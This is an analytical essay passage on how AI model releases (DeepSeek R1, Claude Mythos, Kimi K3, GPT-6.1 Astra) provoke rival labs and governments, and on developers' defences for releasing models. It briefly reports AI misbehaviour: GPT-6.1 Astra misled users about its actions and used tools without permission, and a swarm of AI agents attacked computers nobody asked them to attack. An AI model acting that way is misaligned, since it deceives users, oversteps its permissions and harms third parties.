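On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. A week later, shares in the American chip company Nvidia fell by 17%, which removed almost $600 billion from its market value. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases".

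Executives rarely admit so plainly that a rival has changed their schedule, but Altman never said which releases he meant. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but its timing doesn't show that R1 sped it up, because Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. He also had a reason to sound energetic in late January, when investors were wondering whether American labs had wasted their money. His post is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to move faster, but weaker evidence that it actually did so.

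Some official reactions were clearly responses to DeepSeek's release of R1. Before the end of January 2025, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's models, and the governor of Texas banned them from state devices. These measures cost very little. Tighter limits on chips would cost more, and their link to R1 is less certain. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, recounts that in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. Two members of Congress had cited DeepSeek in January when they asked for such a limit. But the United States had been tightening its chip rules since 2022, and Trump reversed the decision in July after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, on condition that the government received a share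 of the revenue.

In June 2026 officials were still arguing about DeepSeek. An interagency panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which bars companies from buying sensitive American technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials can be alarmed by a release and still do little about it for seventeen months because they care more about a trade negotiation.

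### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive work such as finding and repairing software flaws. These limits made it harder for criminals to get the model, so the launch enabled fewer attacks than an open release would have. The limits did much less to avoid provoking a response from governments, since every government learned from the announcement what such a model could do.

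The US government reacted most sharply. By June it had barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it. Officials and others told reporters that the model's powers had "spooked" people inside the administration, according to an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two weeks later the government lifted the ban without explaining why.

This is one of the few episodes in which people clearly lost something, because they could not use a system they had helped to build. The evidence that the model prompted the ban is reasonably good, because officials connected the two, though anonymously. It is less clear which event alarmed them. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that by early June Anthropic was also preparing to release Mythos-class models to the public. Officials may have feared that plan more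 than the restricted preview.

Other official reactions may make people safer. In May Trump dropped a draft order that would have required companies to submit their models for a 90-day safety review. On 2 June he signed a weaker order, which set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks (Fudan University, 2026). In August the administration went further and told the leading developers that it would review new models so that nobody could use them to build biological weapons or break into classified systems.

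If Mythos led to these reviews, Anthropic deserves some credit for them. But the August policy exempts open models, including many Chinese ones, although an executive briefed on it said they could be just as dangerous. If reviews delay new models, customers might switch to unreviewed ones, and the officials who wrote the exemption would be partly to blame for any resulting harm.

The effect on competitors is harder to determine. OpenAI announced models with similar abilities soon afterwards, but such models take months to build, so it must have started before it saw Mythos. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. On that estimate, governments would have faced the same problem by 2028 at the latest, even if Anthropic had never announced anything.

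### How the US military responded to Mythos

The best-documented military response followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would not supply products for the domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products from military use. About two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, and one former official recalled that "panic set in", because the department had just barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet.

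The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, did not keep to the ban for long, if at all. It was using Mythos within twelve days of the announcement, according to two sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It was reportedly one of about 40 organisations with access from the start. Officials later said that the agency was using the model to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency.

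The release enabled the NSA's response, since the agency could not have tested Mythos without access to it. It is less clear whether the release provoked the response. Intelligence agencies were breaking into foreign networks long before 2026, so the model may have changed their tools but not their aims. Small Wars Journal and TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* both point out that no public report confirms that the NSA has used Mythos in a live attack. If it does, Anthropic will not be able to call that use unforeseeable. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models*, the company had told Politico that it was open to offensive operations with the model.

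OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps* describes how the Pentagon used Mythos to patch software across the government while it was still getting rid of Anthropic's other products. That response probably prevented some harm, because a foreign agency can't exploit a flaw that the model has helped to close.

The same spring, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, set up a task force to put commercial AI models on the most secret networks. Politico called the development of models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers the immediate trigger, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Mythos was the first example, but OpenAI's models were also in this group. As with the lab that drops its test after two launches, each release contributed something,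 and it is hard to say that any one of them was necessary.

Cyber Command also had its own plans. By late April it was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, and its chief AI officer said its operators were already well equipped, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). His comments suggest that its schedule did not depend on one product.

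On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum from October 2024. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons soon afterwards, and thought this could radically change the American approach to AI in war. If Mythos had caused that change, it would be the most serious military response to any release so far.

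The evidence for this is little more than timing. Parts of the memorandum seem to respond to Anthropic's behaviour as a supplier, and they fit the February dispute better than the April launch. They require agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, and they bar companies from disabling, without the government's permission, any AI system that the military depends on.

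The Pentagon's push to adopt AI also began before Mythos. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform with a version of Google's Gemini, and a senior official said there was "no prize for second place". On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). An official told the New York Times that the department had recently started using a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. If the department adopts every new model this quickly, it is not reacting to any particular one. A developer can predict this behaviour much more easily than a panic, and so has less excuse for ignoring it.

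Some Chinese officials responded to the new American models by talking privately about arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former member of the US National Security Council, thought these officials saw a gap in capability and were more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defence. These conversations may come to nothing, but an alarmed government can also choose to negotiate.

### Kimi K3

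In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it could compete with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American technology shares fell, and Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared the fall to the one after R1. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was examining whether Chinese companies had built models with stolen American technology, and that sanctions and the Entity List were possible penalties. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot by name.

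He claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and had kept switching its method of access to avoid detection. He also claimed that it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it is not allowed to buy, and had used more of them in Thailand. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports both claims in detail. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House about the chips, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

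Kratsios named the model, so K3 certainly caused the accusation. It is harder to say whether K3 caused anything more. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), which reports from the Chinese side, describes how the dispute turned into a debate about banning Chinese open models altogether. But Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to extract more than 3.4 million exchanges from its Claude models, and in May the government had issued a memo repeating that Chinese companies could not buy Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes months of official unease before the launch. Chinese models had also been winning American customers. According to *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* (Singh), they had accounted for at least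 30% of business use each week since February on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models.

The most important measure came four months later, on 15 November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Kratsios said Moonshot had done this in Thailand. The bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. The Treasury's role suggests a link to the July threats against Chinese AI companies, because its head was one of the two officials who made them.

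The rest of the evidence suggests that the rule had a longer history. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) mentions neither Moonshot nor K3. Chinese companies had been renting chips in South-East Asia for years, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) presents the rule as a specific response to that trade. The bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm also thinks the announcement reveals a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. K3 may have helped one side win, but no document shows that it did.

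On 23 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba on the Entity List, along with a chip-rental firm called Megaspeed and six other entities in South-East Asia. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* does not name Moonshot among them, so the company whose release had caused the uproar had apparently avoided being listed, at least for the time being. If the July alarm contributed to the listings, the listed companies would have a complaint against the officials who chose them, and only a very weak one against Moonshot.

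Kratsios's first claim is also awkward for Anthropic. If he was right, the release of Fable enabled Moonshot to build K3, which then provoked the US government. Any harm from the American response would have depended on two free choices: Moonshot's, which breached Anthropic's terms of service, and the government's. On Hosein's view, these choices would considerably reduce Anthropic's responsibility. Blomberg would ask whether Anthropic could have foreseen them. It could certainly have foreseen Moonshot's, since it had already complained about 3.4 million fraudulent exchanges.

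### GPT-6.1 Astra and the effect of holding back

If releases make rivals hurry, a cancelled release might let them slow down. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model misled users about its actions more often than earlier versions did. It also used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

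Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The launch is almost no evidence of how Anthropic responded, since companies don't prepare launches in an afternoon and are unlikely to cancel one at a few hours' notice. Rivals' actions over the following weeks are better evidence, and the closest to restraint was Anthropic's training delay in November. That delay came too late to be an obvious response, and its stated purpose was to make Anthropic's own work safer. Altman and Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace before OpenAI's cancellation.

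There is no public evidence that any rival slowed down because OpenAI did. Delays are harder to detect than earlier launches, however, because a lab can quietly postpone a product that nobody knew about. Rivals also learned only that one model had failed and that OpenAI meant to fix it, which is far from the convincing commitment to caution that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues think would make competitors relax. Some American officials think a pause by an American lab mainly helps another country. People in the administration asked "What about China?" in response to the more than 1,300 AI workers who had called for slower development by August.

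### Which reactions have the best evidence

The table ranks the main reactions by the strength of the evidence that a release provoked them, from strongest to weakest. It leaves out the NSA's use of Mythos because that release gave the NSA the means to act.

| Reaction | Evidence that the release caused it | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|
| Google hurries Bard after ChatGPT | Internal memo, recording and accounts from staff | Warning from reviewers reportedly removed; no injured users |
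| US officials accuse Moonshot after K3 | Public statement that names the model | None beyond the threats |
| OpenAI promises earlier releases after R1 | Altman's post | None |
| US government bars foreigners from Mythos | Anonymous officials | Users and engineers lose access for two weeks |
| Cyber Command and the NSA form a task force | Press report that blames a class of models | None |
| China publishes its AI plan after AlphaGo | Impressions of two government advisers | None traced to the matches |
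| US restricts remote access to chips after K3 | Timing, and a resemblance to the charges against Moonshot | None so far |
| Trump orders faster military adoption after Mythos | Timing | None |

Google comes first because its managers were talking to their own staff and several kinds of evidence agree. Public statements are a little less reliable. Altman was reassuring investors, and Kratsios belonged to an administration that already wanted to punish Chinese companies. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement, and someone who trusts anonymous officials more than executives could reasonably put the Mythos ban above Altman's post.

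The evidence gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger. A chatbot launched too early can be withdrawn the next day, and reporters could document how it happened. A change in the policy on autonomous weapons could lead to many deaths, but the only evidence linking it to a release is that it came a few weeks later. This is partly because governments keep their reasons secret, and partly because large institutions seldom take major action for a single reason. The bigger the response, the less likely it is that it depended on a single launch.

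### Faster launches and weaker checks

A company can launch sooner without dropping any safety tests, for example by leaving out features or releasing a product it had already finished. Altman's post is about dates and does not mention testing. ChatGPT is the only one of these releases for which there is specific evidence that a competitor weakened its safety work in response, and Gennai disputes the most damaging part of that evidence.

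There is better evidence that testing became shorter in general. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's process, that some testers now had only days to examine new models. One person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. The sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The report appeared less than three months after R1's release, but it described pressure from several competitors and did not trace the change to any one launch.

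Competition can also weaken a government's checks. Trump dropped the 90-day review in May 2026 partly because he was persuaded that such a long delay would give Chinese companies an advantage. The decision, the reason and the lost safeguard are all documented more clearly than in any of the cases involving labs. But the reason was the general progress of Chinese AI rather than any particular release.

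In the survey behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts who rated competition between developers or states gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 7% chance with practical, affordable precautions. The panel also considered the developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly every risk. They used "responsible" to mean a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence, so this finding is better evidence of who should act than of who deserves blame.

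The researchers collected these opinions in late 2025, before Mythos or K3 were released, and they warn that the percentages describe beliefs, not measured frequencies. An expert who has watched labs push each other to move faster for three years may well be right about the danger even if they cannot name a launch that led to an accident.

Few cases have been proven, but we would expect that even if labs did cut tests after their rivals' launches. Launch dates are public, but a company that drops a test has good reason to keep quiet about it, and reporters learned about Google's reviewers only because people inside the company talked. To find out whether a real Lab B cut tests in response to Lab A's launches, an investigator would need Lab B's testing schedules from the weeks before and after each launch, and no lab has published such schedules.

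## What developers foresaw and how they defend their releases

Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI tried to predict how its rivals would react. It published part of the result in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that came out with the model. A short section covers "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

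### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI asked forecasters how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model would be sold would affect measurable signs of acceleration. According to a footnote, OpenAI judged the forecasters' expertise by their record in forecasting competitions, so they were not necessarily specialists in AI. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

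OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and it gave no reason in the card. It did say that quiet publicity may achieve little when a model has new abilities that people can easily try, a lesson it drew from recent launches. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced only as a "research preview" but which gained a million users in five days.

It is unclear whether OpenAI delayed GPT-4 at all to influence how its rivals behaved. In the GPT-4 system card, it wrote that concern about racing was one of the reasons it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Some early quotations of this sentence give eight months, but OpenAI's own copy gives six. Elsewhere in the card, the company dates its preparations to early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch, and adds in a footnote that some safety testing began earlier.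 Whichever figure is right, OpenAI needed much of that time to make its own model safer, so the figure doesn't show how long it delayed the launch because of its rivals.

The company also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the model was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competitors' products, and that government innovation policies and scientists sharing know-how could speed up AI development.

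OpenAI called its method experimental and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters thought a delay would reduce the acceleration by a twentieth or by half. Lab A would be in a similar position if its advisers said waiting would make Lab B less likely to cut its tests, but didn't say whether the release would then raise that likelihood by 35 points or 5.

Even so, the forecast makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen a race. A large lab that could easily have hired forecasters gains no moral excuse by not hiring them, even if it leaves less evidence for a court. Holding the forecast against OpenAI may still seem to punish it for asking for one, and a cautious company might decide never to ask.

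It is not clear that any developer has published a comparable forecast since. OpenAI (2025) reported in its GPT-4.5 system card that the model posed no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. That finding concerns the model itself, and a model no more dangerous than its predecessors could still frighten a competitor into hurrying, especially if it was cheaper or more popular.

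### Promises about racing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company repeated the promise in a footnote to the discussion of racing in the GPT-4 system card.

A promise like this could create the special duty that, on Bazargan's account, removes any discount for provoked harm. But it covers only rivals that OpenAI considers careful. Lab B, which drops its tests when frightened, would not qualify, so OpenAI could race against the kind of competitor that is most dangerous to alarm without breaking the promise.

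*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April 2026, does not include the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The list doesn't mention the charter, so it doesn't expressly withdraw anything, although it commits the company to being transparent about when, how and why its principles change. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further, but doesn't specify what would trigger them.

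Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. If he is right, helping one project finish first could be dangerous even if its managers are careful. That is a fair objection to the old promise to help, but it doesn't show that several companies should race instead.

Anthropic's best-known dispute about racing followed its launch of Claude 3 in March 2024. The company had trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. When it claimed that the largest Claude 3 model beat GPT-4 on most common tests, some supporters objected that its leaders had led them to believe it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics could not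 point to a written commitment that ruled out the launch.

If Anthropic's leaders did knowingly create that expectation, they owed something to people who had relied on it, for example by investing or taking a job. Those people's complaint would be about candour, and it would be just as strong if no rival had reacted to Claude 3. People later injured by a rival's model could make the same complaint only if they had relied on the same assurances.

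The debate over whether Claude 3 provoked competitors also raised the question of how a developer would release a model sooner. If OpenAI had brought its next model forward by three months, it would have had to shorten some stage of the work. Shorter training would have produced a weaker model and defeated the purpose, so OpenAI would most likely have cut time from safety tests and user trials. Defenders of the launch doubted that OpenAI would change its plans at all, because GPT-4 was already a year old and Google had published similar results for Gemini Ultra.

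OpenAI launched GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3. Employees later told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its safety testing into a week, but OpenAI denied cutting corners. The reported pressure was to meet a launch date, and nobody has shown that Claude 3 determined that date.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers have since added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception.

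These clauses make provoked harm easier to foresee, because a developer about to release a system with poor safeguards can read in a public document that its rivals may relax theirs in response. The rivals are still responsible if they do, since announcing a decision in advance does not justify it.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's general pledge to pause. Earlier versions had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower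 any of its existing safeguards, though the centre's initial reaction to the change was rather negative.

Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic replaced the general pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

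| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better precaution at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

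Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not. That is probably the usual situation, given Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors is more useful. In an assurance game, where each lab prefers to be careful if the others are, this promise could give a rival the confidence to keep its tests, provided the rival could see that Anthropic was keeping its own.

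A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. The October 2024 exception weakens this complaint only a little, because an exception for emergencies is much narrower than a rule that usually lets the company proceed.

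Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down alone reduced the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but the model assumes that every lab keeps doing safety research, so it omits the loss that worried Anthropic. The company's decision to delay training in November suggests that acting alone is sometimes feasible. Anthropic had kept the appendix on competitors when it issued version 3.4 in July.

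### Calls for a slower pace

Staff at AI companies publicly called for slower development in July 2026. Amodei (2026) agreed that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

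Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. On that view, OpenAI lost little by ignoring its forecasters. But governments could also have used the time to prepare. A six-month delay would have moved GPT-4's launch to September 2023, and Britain did not set up its AI Safety Institute until that November. Governments may, however, have needed GPT-4's release to persuade them to start preparing.

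Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit the leading company, which is a good reason for outsiders to check any limits on speed, though it doesn't show that the limits would be a mistake. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* identifies a tension in Amodei's plan, since he wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. Export controls may widen that lead, but they may also give China another reason to hurry.

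By September, Amodei had written that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make serious risks more acute. Anthropic therefore can't defend a model launch by saying it didn't foresee its rivals' haste, and has to rely on other defences.

### Someone else would have released it

A developer may reply that its decision hardly matters because a competitor would soon have launched a similar model. Suppose there is a 75% chance that another lab would have done so if Lab A had held back, and that Lab B would have reacted to that launch in the same way. Lab A's launch then makes a difference only in the remaining 25% of cases, so it raises the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.6.

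This calculation is legitimate, and a lab that ignored it would overestimate what it could achieve by waiting. If another lab would have launched a similar model, the expected loss from Lab A's launch falls from $1.6 million to $400,000. The value it adds also falls, from $1 million to $250,000, because customers would have received similar benefits from the other lab. The launch's net value is still negative, at minus $150,000. Allowing for the other lab changes the result only if a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would have occurred anyway.

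Benefits and harms can differ in this way if Lab A's model is safer than the one that would have taken its place. This is probably the best version of the defence for a careful developer. But it works only if Lab A's launch prevents the more dangerous one, and competitors who lose the race to release a model usually release theirs anyway. Customers then have both models, and Lab B has two releases to worry about instead of one.

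Every lab can make the same argument. If four labs have equally alarming models ready to launch and each expects the others to go ahead, each can put its replaceability at 100% and its contribution at zero. When all four launch, Lab B's risk still rises by the full 1.6 points. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference. The four launches form such a set, as do the shots of the two assassins whose bullets were each enough to kill.

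Parfit's principle supports a duty to seek an agreement, because the four labs could together prevent what none can prevent alone. It doesn't make it useful for a single lab to hold back. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. When the company justifies proceeding on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

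The policy's definition of that argument compares the risks from Anthropic's own systems with the risks "unavoidably" posed by others. The word "unavoidably" is doubtful, because competitors may be moving fast partly in response to Anthropic, and some of those risks may therefore be avoidable. If a competitor has a model ready this year because of Lab A's launch last year, Lab A can't treat that competitor's readiness as unavoidable.

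If the substitute would have arrived three months later, Lab A still brought Lab B's reaction forward by three months. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. Anyone who accepts this has to give some weight to losing three months.

### Weighing the benefits

Amodei's case for AI is partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each month of delay means more deaths, and a developer that considered only the accidents it might provoke would be ignoring people who matter as much as the accident victims.

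Only the benefits of launching a model in March instead of June can justify choosing March, though, and these are much smaller than the benefits of AI as a whole. A lab could also give medical researchers early access without a general launch. Restricted access doesn't prevent alarm, as the response to Mythos showed, but it lets a lab provide some of the most valuable uses while it waits to see how others react.

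Altman makes a different argument for releasing models early, a practice OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He argues that people need time to understand each new level of ability, and that a series of modest releases gives them practice before the next one. Altman recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker model, and says the worry was misplaced. A large secret advance might also alarm governments more than ten small public ones.

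This is a good argument for taking small steps but a weaker one for taking them quickly, because the public needs time between releases as well as the releases themselves. GPT-2 offers a limited lesson because OpenAI had worried mainly about what people would do with the model. ChatGPT is a better test of how competitors react, and Google's reaction was not reassuring.

### Staying at the frontier

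OpenAI's charter defends competing by arguing that a company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Amodei says that using 2023 models to study today's dangers is like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology.

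These are strong reasons for safety researchers to have access to capable models, but weaker reasons for releasing them, because a lab can study a model it keeps private, as Anthropic did in 2022. Release helps research mostly through sales, which pay for chips and salaries. A lab that sold nothing might soon have no advanced model to study. A developer that relies on this defence should therefore be able to show how much of a launch's revenue goes to safety research, and whether a later launch would have paid for nearly as much.

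In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a leading company has more power to draw others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence others to some extent. He thinks Anthropic's record over six years supports its strategy despite many mistakes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that footnote against Amodei. If a company in second place can also spread good practice, it can get part of the benefit of leading without the extra acceleration that leading causes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encourages its competitors both to be more responsible and to race towards AI beyond human ability, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the most responsible practices are inadequate. The disagreement depends largely on how safe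 careful development can be. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it.

### Credit for good responses

Amodei calls the spread of good practice a "race to the top" and describes how hiring can contribute to it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates mention a practice to please their new employer, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

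The clearest example came after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and within days Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. A competitor publicly accepted a specific proposal, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the harmful reactions. By Mowshowitz's account, however, neither company has provided access as full as an employee's, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

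OpenAI's managers chose freely to copy Anthropic, just as Google's chose freely to hurry after ChatGPT came out. If a rival's free choice meant that the first company wasn't responsible for the response, Anthropic would deserve no credit for OpenAI's promise. So a developer that takes credit for good responses can't disown bad ones by saying that its rivals chose them. Amodei mostly avoids this inconsistency, because he admits that leading the field speeds it up.

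A developer could appeal to intention to defend taking more credit for good responses to its releases than blame for bad ones. Anthropic wants its rivals to adopt better safeguards and only foresees that they may hurry. On Blomberg's account, someone who intends a result can deserve more praise or blame for it than someone who only foresees it, so Anthropic could deserve a great deal of credit for the safeguards and less blame for the hurry. This is a reasonable argument about how much blame Anthropic deserves, but it doesn't support the claim that a rival's freedom removes the blame.

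People seem to assign more blame for harmful side effects than praise for helpful ones. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Participants also gave him much more blame for the harm than praise for the help. A developer that launches a model for profit may therefore receive much blame if a rival responds by cutting its tests, but little praise if the rival improves them.

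Assigning credit, like assigning blame, requires asking whether the competitor would have acted anyway. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman as saying that slowing the pace had already been a major subject of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. OpenAI might have adopted outside evaluators without Amodei's essay, perhaps later or in a weaker form, in which case Anthropic deserves less credit than the sequence of events suggests.

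OpenAI's good response was to an essay and a commitment, not to a model release. Anthropic's position as a leading developer probably helped it get attention, and that position depends on its earlier releases. But a developer can't justify its next release by crediting it with all the benefit of the next good idea it proposes.

Suppose Lab A publishes its testing method on the day of its planned launch, and this raises the chance that Lab C, another competitor, tests fully from 50% to 80%. If Lab C's model has the same accident risks as Lab B's, this prevents an expected loss of $1.2 million. Lab A's launch provokes an expected loss of $1.6 million at Lab B, so the net expected loss is $400,000. After adding the other $1 million of benefits, the launch and the method are together worth $600,000.

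The method alone is worth $1.2 million. Publishing it alongside the less alarming launch raises the total to $1.5 million. Lab C's improvement is therefore a strong reason for Lab A to publish its testing method, but it is a reason to prefer the more alarming launch only if Lab C would otherwise ignore the method.
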